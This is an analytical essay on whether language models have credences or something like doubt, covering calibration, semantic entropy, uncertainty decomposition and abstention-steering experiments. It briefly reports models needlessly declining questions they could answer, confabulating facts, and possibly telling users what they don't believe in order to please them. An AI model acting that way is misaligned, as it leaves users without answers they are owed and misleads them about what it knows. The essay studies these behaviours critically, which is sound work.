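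Keeling and Street first ask whether researchers mean it literally when they say that a model is confident. This might be shorthand for claims about which token comes next, but researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and logic, not just about tokens. It might also be shorthand for useful numbers that someone can extract from a model. Keeling and Street reply that many of these researchers want to build honest systems, which report their own confidence faithfully, and explicitly worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the researchers think the model has real confidence to report.

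If talk of a model's confidence is literal, it could be false. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that models have credences. The best argument is that credences would explain what models can do. For example, a model can find its way around a simulated building using text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. It might instead rely on statistical patterns in language. Probes that predict whether a statement is true also provide some evidence, but they would succeed even if the model had desires that correlated with the truth, and a belief-like state might not come in degrees. This evidence may also be weaker than it looks, because Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, found that two well-known methods of measuring models' beliefs fail to generalise in very basic ways.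 They nonetheless reject recent arguments that models can't have beliefs.

Keeling and Street's last worry is that, even if models have credences, the three methods might not track them. A reported percentage is one random draw among several that the model could have produced. Repeated sampling deals with the randomness, but its results depend on the temperature and on whether the program excludes improbable tokens before it draws. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, normally 1, and excluding no tokens. They still lack a reason to expect the resulting spread of answers to match the model's credences.

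Their objection to output probabilities applies directly to the Minimal Assent Connection, because they consider and reject the same formula under another name. The formula counts "yes" because of what the word means, yet it ignores "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim. If it included them, there would be no obvious way to combine, say, a probability of 0.70 for "yes" and 0.12 for "probably" into one credence.

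Keeling and Street are more convincing here, at least about doubt. Suppose that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.06, "no" 0.01, and "I'm not sure" and similar replies the remaining 0.93. The formula yields a credence of 0.86, although the model would nearly always say that it was unsure. Hofweber and colleagues have a reason for leaving such replies out, but doing so makes the formula least informative for the models that hedge most.

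Keeling and Street also note that a model's probabilities can differ between "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?". This objection is less serious, since people's survey answers also depend on wording and we still think people have degrees of confidence. But it does count against equating a model's credence with the probability after any one prompt.

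### What calibration shows

Output probabilities often predict accuracy, which would be surprising if they bore no relation to confidence. An early study by Kadavath and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), gave models a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability of "true" as the confidence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises the result as showing that models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be right. Nakkiran and colleagues also found good calibration in base models, which supports the same conclusion.

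*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* provides recent figures for six pairs of open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each pair consisting of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A to D as confidence. They sorted these confidences into ten bands and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band, is the expected calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. These are the averages over the six pairs:

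| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Tuned, without the chat format | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Tuned, with the chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Tuning made the models slightly more accurate but much worse calibrated, and the chat format caused only a small part of the calibration loss. The effect varied widely across models. With the chat format, calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are much weaker than the best systems of 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to those systems.

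Base models have better-calibrated probabilities than tuned models, but according to Hofweber and colleagues, base models generally have no beliefs, while tuned models might. This is awkward for the view that token probabilities are credences, though not contradictory, since a system can have credences and be overconfident. But on Hofweber and colleagues' theory, good calibration in base models can't be evidence of credences.

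The damage also seems partly avoidable. In ordinary tuning, the target probability for each next token is 1. Label smoothing moves a little of that probability to the other tokens, so the training no longer rewards complete certainty. According to *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), this lowers calibration error on MMLU with almost no effect on accuracy. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same for multilingual versions of such tests. Both papers suggest that tuning hurts calibration because it makes the network's internal representations of different prompts less diverse.

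The six pairs of models also give some support to Keeling and Street's worry about tracking. When the researchers had the larger tuned Gemma model assess each answer option separately, its calibration error was 0.32 by the probability of "true" and 0.68 by the percentages it stated. Its error by the answer letters was 0.25. If all three methods accurately measured the same credence, they would give the same error on the same questions. The errors differ, so at most one of the methods can be accurate.

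### Why calibration is not enough

A well-calibrated model's probabilities may carry very little information about which answers are right, like those of the forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every morning. The base version of the smaller Gemma model had a calibration error of only 0.02 when the researchers used the probability of "true" as its confidence in each option. Its Brier score, averaged over the options, was 0.188. Someone who knew nothing about the questions would score almost the same, 0.1875, by giving every option 25%, since one option in four is correct. The larger Llama base model was about as well calibrated, with an error of 0.03, but its Brier score was lower, at 0.099, so its probabilities did distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

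A number can be informative and calibrated without being the system's own credence. Suppose that engineers record how often a model is right at each level of output probability and use the record to convert later output probabilities into percentages. These percentages could be perfectly calibrated, but the model never receives them and would behave the same way without them. The engineers could use them to judge how far to trust an answer, but they couldn't conclude that the model itself had that degree of confidence.

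Output probabilities directly affect what a model writes, because the program draws the next token from them. But a degree of confidence has to do more than determine the reply to one question. Someone who is 60% confident that a shop is open might phone before setting out, or take a second list for another shop. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for attributing beliefs to a model, which *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* lists as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Calibration helps with accuracy but is little evidence of the other three. On use, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices vary as if they had degrees of belief, though the probabilities researchers elicit are only a rough guide to these.

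### Probabilities inside the network

A better candidate for a credence may lie in the network's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that language models represent the world, and one experiment they discuss, by Adam Shai and colleagues, concerns degrees of confidence. Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences from a source with hidden states. An example of such a source is a machine that switches between two settings and prints mostly A in one and mostly B in the other. Someone who sees only the letters can't be sure which setting the machine is in, but can assign a probability to each setting and update it after every letter.

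Shai and colleagues found that the transformers had learned to do something similar. Their internal activity encoded probabilities for the hidden states, arranged geometrically as the theory of optimal prediction requires. It also contained information about possible futures beyond the next token. Goldstein and Levinstein say that this information in effect represents the network's credences about the hidden state. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the probabilities concern whatever produced the symbols, which makes it harder to object that they are only about text. But the source was an artificial process with well-defined hidden states, and the experiment doesn't show whether a chat model has a similar internal state about who directed *Fight Club*.

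Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that models have beliefs. They say nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and a model's behaviour can change markedly with a small change in the prompt. They regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. The second reply would allow the model to have beliefs but would undermine the Minimal Assent Connection, which works only if a model's answers reveal what it believes.

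The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state counts as a belief only if it can change in response to strong contrary evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can meet this condition, even though their weights are fixed after training, because models learn from what is in the prompt. They cite a study in which GPT-2, an early language model, learned from examples in roughly the way that Bayes' theorem prescribes. Hofweber and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model, so they don't apply norms of belief revision to present models. If text in a prompt can be evidence, a model's credence that Fincher directed the film could fall when a user supplies a cast list naming another director, but the change would last only for that conversation.

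## The view that token probabilities are not uncertainty about the world

Softmax gives a probability to the word "heads", not to a coin landing heads. On the confidence view, a suitable prompt and formula can turn the word's probability into the event's. Critics disagree because a model's output probabilities are about what to write, and the best text can have a very different probability from the event it describes.

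Wagner and Abend (2026) make the most detailed case in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They separate three tasks that people give language models: continuing a text, giving the best response to a request, and estimating how likely an event is. Each task calls for a different distribution over the same words.

### One coin and three distributions

Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, and 80% of the sentences people write about its tosses mention heads (both figures are invented).

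If "heads" follows "The coin landed on" 80% of the time in the text a model is trained on, the model should give "heads" a probability of 0.80. This would equal the chance of heads only if the text consisted of faithful reports of tosses. Writers often leave out the obvious and dwell on the unusual. Wagner and Abend mention a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow.

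Suppose a user asks a model to call an unseen toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that always says "heads" will be right 60% of the time. A model that says "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% of the time will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So the best distribution for guessing gives "heads" a probability of 1, even though the coin may well land tails. But a user who wants to know how likely heads is needs a probability of 0.60.

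| Task | What the probabilities should match | "Heads" | "Tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | How often writers use each word | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Guess the toss | The single best answer | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Estimate the chance | How often the coin lands each way | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The same thing happens with grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" roughly the probability it has in real text. If a user quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the probability of "are" should be close to 1. Wagner and Abend criticise researchers who treated such a gap between the two probabilities as a defect in the models.

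A model's guesses match the chance of an unseen event only if the model estimates that chance correctly and chooses its answers at random in proportion to the estimate. Choosing at random lowers accuracy, as the coin example shows, so training that rewards correct answers discourages it. On this view, tuned models should give their answers higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies. Researchers usually call this overconfidence, but Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to treat the gap as a failure of calibration, because the two quantities were never supposed to match.

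For example, one model might answer a question about when Mark Bils was born with "March 22, 1958", while another gives the same date and adds that it isn't sure. If that date is the best guess available to both, both should give it every time, however likely it is to be wrong. The second model would express its doubt in the words "not sure", and its probability of outputting the date would carry no information about that doubt. This objection goes further than Keeling and Street's worry that output probabilities may measure credences badly, since it applies even to a model with perfectly accurate credences.

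Output probabilities can be far from real chances. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model to flip a coin and to do nine similar things, such as rolling a die, and told them to reply only with the result. Both models answered "heads" in all ten coin flips. In the five where the prompt specified a fair coin, "heads" had an average probability of 0.998 or more, so the entropy was close to 0 instead of 1 bit.

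The figure probably reflects these models' habit of answering "heads", not certainty that the coin would land that way. Always saying "heads" doesn't reduce accuracy when the coin is fair. But real models don't always match one of the three ideals. GPT-4.1's choices in rock, paper, scissors had an average probability of about 0.5, which is too high for a random choice and too low for a policy of always giving one answer.

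Wagner and Abend propose having the model state the probability in its reply, which they call second-order prediction. Exaggerating would then make the reply less accurate, because "60%" is the accurate answer to a question about the chance. They concede that models often state poorly calibrated numbers, but attribute this to the models' limited knowledge and reasoning, which training can improve. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides simulated worlds with exactly known chances, so researchers can check each stated probability. These checks do not show whether the model also knows something about itself.

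### Many wordings for one meaning

Even a model that matches its text perfectly spreads probability over different ways of saying the same thing. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3, "France's capital Paris" 0.2 and "Rome" 0.1. The entropy over these strings is about 1.85 bits, close to the 2 bits of an even four-way split. But the first three strings make the same claim, and their probabilities sum to 0.9. The entropy over the two meanings is about 0.47 bits, so most of the apparent uncertainty is about phrasing.

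Semantic entropy measures the uncertainty that remains in a model's answers after differences in phrasing are removed. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question. A second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, adjusted for length, and computes the entropy over the groups. If the probabilities are unavailable, it uses each group's share of the answers instead, so nine answers meaning Paris and one meaning Rome give group probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

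The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked the same question about the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes names G12D. The three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday were also confabulations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic problems. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless method would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. These are the averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set:

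| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Probability that the model gives to its answer being true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning therefore recovered a good deal of information that differences in wording had hidden. The models in this test are old, but the result shows that output probabilities can help predict errors despite the critics' point about wording.

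Semantic entropy depends on how the second model groups the answers. When LLaMA 2 was asked about the launch of a television service, some replies gave the year as 1998 and others gave the date as 1 October 1998. The second model put these in separate groups, so the method flagged a confabulation, although the replies were compatible and the date was right. Hedged replies are even harder to group, and Wagner and Abend ask which event a string like "probably heads" should count towards.

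A more serious limit is that some errors don't vary. If a model gives the same wrong answer five times, the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for a fact the model had learned thoroughly. Farquhar and colleagues don't try to detect such errors, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes them its main objection to semantic entropy. According to *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% of queries that produced hallucinations on a dataset of ambiguous questions, and for 99% on a dataset of financial summaries.

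However, even when all the answers agreed, token-level uncertainty was typically higher for hallucinated queries than for the others on six of seven datasets. This complicates the argument about wording, because some of the variation that semantic entropy discards as phrasing evidently carries information about error.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most current methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty only cluster its outputs, so they measure how consistent the model is with itself, not whether it is right. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) adds that tests can overstate how well these methods work, because the methods score best at flagging answers where the model has already expressed uncertainty. A signal that mostly repeats stated uncertainty is little help in finding doubt that the reply doesn't express.

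### A coin toss and an unknown fact

Even if answers were grouped perfectly by meaning, semantic entropy would not identify the source of the uncertainty. If a model is split 50/50 on a fair coin toss and on whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", the semantic entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but only the second question has an answer to look up.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that this difference may not matter to someone who has to answer at once, but it does when they can decline, wait or look for information. In their example, a weather forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate is doubtful. More data would help with the 20% estimate but not with the 50% chance. To check things as a person in doubt does, a system needs some way to tell which questions are worth checking.

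Entropy can't supply this, as Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the true distribution of answers, and epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one. The two add up to the total uncertainty. In bits, the examples come out like this:

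| Question | True distribution | Model's distribution | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Kichwa" | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model's distribution is the same in both rows, so no calculation that uses only this distribution can tell the two questions apart. Tomov and colleagues prove that the problem arises for any distribution over two or more answers.

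One way around this is to compare several models. The entropy of their average prediction equals the average of their individual entropies plus a term for how much they disagree, and researchers take the disagreement as the epistemic part. If two models both give 50/50 for the coin, the average entropy is 1 bit and the disagreement is 0. If one is certain that "kichwa" means "head" and the other is certain that it means "tail", their average prediction is again 50/50, but each model's entropy is 0, so the full bit comes from disagreement.

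*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that there is no practical way to compute the disagreement term for large language models, and uses an approximation based on variance instead. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proposes using small draft models to estimate a large model's epistemic uncertainty.

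Disagreement between models can also mislead. If one model assigns a fair coin a 100% chance of landing heads and another assigns it a 100% chance of landing tails, they disagree as much as possible, yet their average is exactly right. Tomov and colleagues count this as a failure of the method. A defender could reply that the disagreement does indicate ignorance, because each model is badly wrong about the coin even though their errors cancel out.

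To test existing methods for detecting epistemic uncertainty, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions with several right answers. One question asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. They estimated the true distribution of answers from how often each one appears in text alongside the relevant facts, which gave 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. The methods used the consistency of a model's answers, several models together, or a model's internal activity. On these questions, the methods' performance fell close to chance.

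This negative result is important, but its definition of epistemic uncertainty is open to the objection that Wagner and Abend raise elsewhere. Both princesses are correct answers. A model that named Elsa with probability 0.999 would nearly always be right, yet by the formula it would have about 2.4 bits of epistemic uncertainty, more than a model that guessed the meaning of "kichwa" at random. The formula treats a frequency in text as the truth the model should match. This makes sense for a model that continues text, but less so for one that answers questions. The proof doesn't depend on this choice, since it also covers a real coin.

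A more promising idea is to predict answers in pairs. Dai and colleagues cite work from 2024 that connects predicting paired responses with second-order calibration, which concerns how well a model represents its uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. For two tosses of a fair coin, the four possible pairs each have a probability of 0.25. Two correct translations of "kichwa" must agree, so a model that doesn't know whether it means "head" or "tail" should give 0.5 to "head, head", 0.5 to "tail, tail" and 0 to the mixed pairs. The probabilities of single answers are the same in both cases, so only the pairs distinguish them. This is compatible with Tomov and colleagues' proof, which covers only distributions over single answers. However, a model would have to learn such pairs from data, and ordinary text seldom gives several independent answers to the same question.

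Even if aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated, the division might be too simple for language models, because their answers also vary with how a user phrases the prompt. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division too crude for this reason among others. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes research on uncertainty in language models as still largely heuristic.

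### What training selects for

If output probabilities predict errors only partly and for mixed reasons, we can ask what function they serve. Mace and Simion hold that the function of human doubt is to encode the risk of error, and that it comes from our ancestors' history. Training can play the role of that history in a network because it keeps the weight changes that lower the loss.

Critics of the confidence view can argue that pretraining keeps changes to the network because they make it better at matching text. The resulting probabilities may correlate with the risk of error without having the function of representing it, just as a heart makes a sound when it pumps but doesn't have the function of making that sound. Text can also pull the probabilities away from the truth. Wagner and Abend use survey figures in which about 10% of American adults say the Earth is flat. If people wrote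 about the subject in the same proportions, pretraining would push the probability of "flat" towards 0.10. A model with access to scientific evidence should give "flat" a far lower probability, but doing so would increase its loss.

Defenders can reply that for many questions, matching the text and encoding the risk of error are the same task. A quiz book prints the right answer whether or not the model has learned it. A model that hasn't learned it can limit its loss only by spreading probability over the answers it can't rule out. Tomov and colleagues formalize this. When a question has one right answer, their measure of epistemic uncertainty equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer, which is also the training loss. High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty, provided the model's average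 loss is small and it often makes confident predictions.

The defenders are right that the spread isn't a by-product, because it helps lower the loss. This also helps explain why Nakkiran and colleagues found base models so well calibrated. But the loss is the same whether the model was wrong about the world or only about what somebody would write. At most, pretraining gives the distribution the function of encoding the risk of mispredicting text. That risk matches the risk of factual error where the writers knew the answer and wrote it down, as in the quiz book, but differs from it where they were mistaken or left out the obvious.

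Training on correct answers does not close this gap, even if, as Hofweber and colleagues think, it can give a model's internal states the aim of truth. A state can aim at being right without encoding how likely it is to be wrong. Reinforcement learning scores single answers, so a model that rates one answer at 60% and another at 40% does best by always giving the likelier one. As the coin example showed, this pushes the output probability towards 1, so it no longer reflects the 60%.

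Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its pretrained distribution, so some of the original spread of probabilities can survive reward training. This may be why semantic entropy worked on the chat models that Farquhar and colleagues tested. If so, those models' probabilities still carried information about error, although reward training had not optimized them to do so.

Developers could directly reward a model for stating the risk that it is wrong. Suppose they grade stated probabilities with the Brier score, and an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that states 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24, while one that states 100% has an expected penalty of 0.40. Training would then favour the accurate figure, but the model would express the risk in the words of its reply. It could give nearly all its probability to the token "60", so its output would have low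 entropy while reporting considerable uncertainty.

A scoring rule can also reward a model for withholding an answer. If a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and "I don't know" scores zero, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. To do well, it has to track the risk of error somewhere in its internal activity. It could still put nearly all the output probability on "I don't know", so a measure of uncertainty based only on the output's entropy would be close to zero.

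## The view that an internal confidence signal plays the part of doubt

According to a third view, a model has something that works like doubt if an internal state varies with the model's chance of error and controls what the model does next.

Psychologists call this combination metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to control it. A student who notices that she hasn't understood a chapter and rereads it is doing both. Liu, Gani and colleagues survey the research on whether language models can do the same in *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), and find no agreed definition of metacognition for models. Some of the studies they cite report reflective behaviour that resembles metacognition, while others conclude that models are still far from judging their own confidence effectively.

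This view doesn't have to treat the probability of "yes" as a degree of belief, so it avoids the main objections to the confidence view. The signal might not appear in the output distribution. But defenders of this view have to show that the signal has the right effects.

### When the system itself is uncertain

To explain why effects matter, Rosa distinguishes uncertainty in the information, which he calls "epistemic uncertainty", from the system's own uncertainty, which he calls "subjective". Suppose engineers train a network to sort product reviews into sincere and sarcastic. The people who labelled the training data all agreed that "This product sucks" was sincere, but they disagreed about reviews containing "Thanks a lot", so the data don't settle whether those reviews are sincere. If the network still classifies one of them as sincere, exactly as it would a clear case, then the network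 itself is not uncertain, despite the uncertainty in its information.

DeepSeek-V3's answers about Adam Kalai's birthday seem to fit this description. Nothing the model had learned settled the date, and it gave one anyway.

Rosa describes two ways in which a neural network could itself be uncertain. In the first, the uncertainty is distributed across the network's weights. For example, a network that classifies animals but hasn't seen enough bears might label some bears as mammals and give no verdict on others. No single number inside it represents the question of whether all bears are mammals. Its uncertainty about that question lies in how its weights as a whole dispose it to respond. Rosa accepts this as real uncertainty because being undecided about bears in general leaves the network undecided about particular bears, which is a typical effect of uncertainty.

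This kind of uncertainty requires an output that favors neither answer. A network that can output only 1 for "mammal" or 0 for "not a mammal" always picks one. The network must also be built to deal with the question. An animal classifier has no information about where you are right now, but it would be odd to call it uncertain about your location.

The second kind is discrete, or "point-wise" in Rosa's terms. A particular pattern of activity in the output layer represents the uncertainty, such as 0.2 for "bear" and 0.1 for "zebra". A language model's next-token distribution has this form. Rosa argues that such a pattern isn't yet uncertainty, because the network does nothing further with its own output. For it to count as uncertainty, a larger system has to respond to it as uncertain systems do. A training algorithm that corrects the weights after each output doesn't qualify as such a system,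 since it treats confident and unconfident outputs alike.

Suppose a network gives a claim a probability of 85%, and the program around it treats every claim above 80% as true. The program states the claim without qualification and draws further conclusions from it. We could say that the whole system is uncertain but ignores its uncertainty, and criticise it for that. Rosa sees the appeal of this view but points out that a system might contain two networks, one certain and one not, and always follow the certain one. It seems wrong to call that system uncertain, so anyone who calls the first system uncertain needs a rule for telling the two cases apart. Rosa prefers the simpler answer that the 85% was never a state of uncertainty, because it didn't make the system hesitate over anything that depended on the claim.

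This is a demanding standard for a chat system. Under greedy decoding, the program selects a token with a probability of 0.51 just as it selects one with 0.99, so the difference doesn't affect the text. Drawing tokens at random makes the answers vary, but that variation isn't hesitation. Rosa mentions language models only as an example of systems that combine different architectures and leaves a fuller analysis for later work.

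To apply Rosa's test fairly, we have to look at more than one kind of behaviour. A quiz contestant can be unsure and still answer firmly, so the test might seem too strict even for people. But she would probably refuse to bet her house on the answer, so her uncertainty does affect what she does.

### Confidence measured before the choice to abstain

One such behaviour is abstention, which means declining to answer when an answer could have been given. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied it in four phases at Google DeepMind in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They measured a model's confidence when it had to answer, then tested whether that confidence predicted which questions it would decline when given the choice.

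They took 1,000 factual questions and had a small language model write three wrong options for each. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the correct answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. In the first phase, models had to choose one of the four options. GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, was right 63.7% of the time.

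The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to the option it chose. These probabilities were much too high, so they divided the underlying scores by a temperature that made confidence match accuracy on another 1,000 questions. For GPT-4o, the best temperature was 4.1. In what follows, "token-probability confidence" means the rescaled probability.

In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was not to answer. GPT-4o now abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. To find out whether its earlier confidence predicted the abstentions, the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

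probability of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence))

If b is negative, the model abstains less when it is more confident. For GPT-4o, b was −4.87, and a rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The curve also implies a threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues put this threshold at about 77% confidence, using a version of the curve that also accounts for how hard each question is. The exact figure is doubtful, because the coefficients they list for confidence alone (a = 2.746, b = −4.871) give about 56%.

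GPT-4o might have abstained for reasons unrelated to its confidence, so the researchers tested three other explanations:

- Some questions are simply harder. They measured difficulty by GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options in different positions.
- Information about some subjects is harder to find. They measured how closely Wikipedia articles matched each question.
- The model may have learned to decline certain types of question. They used ten numbers that summarised each question's topic and wording.

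None of these predicted abstention nearly as well as confidence did. On a scale of fit where 0 means no better than using the average abstention rate, confidence alone scored 0.106 and each of the others scored below 0.02. This is good evidence that abstention is related to something the earlier confidence signal measures. But 0.106 is still low, so whether GPT-4o abstains must also depend a lot on other factors.

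The other models varied widely:

| Model | Correct when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |

Many of these abstentions were unnecessary. DeepSeek got 67.7% of the questions right in the first phase but answered only 18.0% in the second, so it declined at least 49.7% of all the questions despite having answered them correctly before. GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on those it still answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

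The prompt probably encouraged this. It told the models to be very careful, warned that some questions might have no correct option (all of them had one), and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The wording was the same for every question, so it can't explain why a model declined one and answered another, and it doesn't undermine the link with confidence. But the experiment shows models holding back under instruction, whereas a person in doubt often holds back without being told to.

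Instructions don't always have this effect. Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to give a birthday only if it knew it, and it gave three wrong dates. The DeepSeek model that abstained so often here belongs to the same family, so whether such a model declines evidently depends heavily on the wording and format of the request.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but left it out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time. This was statistically reasonable, since about 40 abstentions provide little data for fitting a curve. But the result matters for the question of doubt, because the model almost always answered the same difficult questions. Kumaran and colleagues describe using confidence to guide abstention as a solution on which different language models converge, but they have shown it in only four of the five models they tested.

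### Steering the signal

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because something else causes both. In the third phase, the researchers therefore used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity they could change. Activation steering means adding a chosen vector to that activity to see how the model's behaviour changes.

They built the vector from questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the five-option format. For each question they calculated a margin:

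margin = confidence in the best real option − confidence in abstaining

The researchers selected 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one, averaged the network's activity at the end of the prompt for each group, and subtracted the low-margin average from the high-margin one. Adding the resulting vector should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less so. They then tested both at various strengths on 500 other questions.

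Steering had a large effect on how often Gemma abstained. It abstained on about 28% of these questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. These figures are averages over layers 30 to 40 of the network. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less. It was 59.2% under the low-confidence push and 53.7% under the high-confidence push.

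The vector clearly affects abstention, but it is less clear that it represents confidence. In the high-margin group, Gemma gave its best option an average of 0.64 and abstaining 0.12. In the low-margin group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. The groups differ both in how sure Gemma was of an answer and in how inclined it was to abstain, so the vector mixes the two. If part of the vector simply affects whether Gemma chooses option 5, we would expect subtracting it to change how often Gemma does so.

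Kumaran and colleagues defend their method by arguing that a steering vector should come from the situation in which researchers apply it, and that confidence forms part of an active decision only when the model can abstain. They also used only correct answers, so that the vector wouldn't reflect the difference between right and wrong, and made sure the chosen options were spread evenly over the numbers 1 to 4. These precautions are sensible, but they don't keep the model's inclination to abstain out of the vector. A vector built from the first phase would have excluded it, because the model couldn't abstain then. If that vector had changed the abstention rate just as much, the causal claim would be much stronger.

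The researchers next studied how the steering worked using mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among the routes that could produce it. Steering can shift confidence from abstaining to the real options, and it can also change the policy, meaning how readily Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence. The shift in confidence accounted for 67.1% of the effect and the change in policy for 26.2%. The share for confidence was 71.0% when the researchers took the difficulty of each question into account.

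However, the measure of the first route comes close to containing the result it is supposed to explain. It is the change in the confidence given to the best real option, minus the change in the confidence given to abstaining. Gemma used greedy decoding, so it abstained exactly when "5" was more probable than every other option. Here is an example in which the unsteered figures are the averages that Kumaran and colleagues report and the steered ones are invented:

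| | Best real option | Abstain | Margin | Gemma's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 0.37 | 0.25 | +0.12 | Answers |
| With steering | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.07 | Abstains |

The measured shift is −0.19, and this same shift turns the answer into an abstention. Any vector that made Gemma abstain more must lower the margin, even one that only gave it a preference for the digit 5. This route was therefore almost guaranteed to account for a large share of the effect, and controlling for difficulty doesn't help. Kumaran and colleagues also report that confidence in the best real option fell as confidence in abstaining rose, with a correlation of −0.89, which they take as a sign of a coherent redistribution of confidence. But probabilities that have to sum to 1 tend to behave this way whatever the cause.

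The third phase therefore identifies a direction in Gemma's activity that controls whether the model answers. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, well before the network computes its output. But the experiment can't show whether the direction represents an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong or only a readiness to decline.

### Changing the threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers varied the instructions without altering the network. They told each model to estimate privately, from 0 to 100, the probability that its answer was correct. The model was to give its answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold, and otherwise choose "5" to ask a better-informed model. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

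People treat doubt similarly when the stakes change. In Mace and Simion's example of the bomb code, high stakes give you better reasons to check without changing your evidence. If a model has a separate confidence signal, a stricter instruction should change how much confidence the model requires without changing how confident it is.

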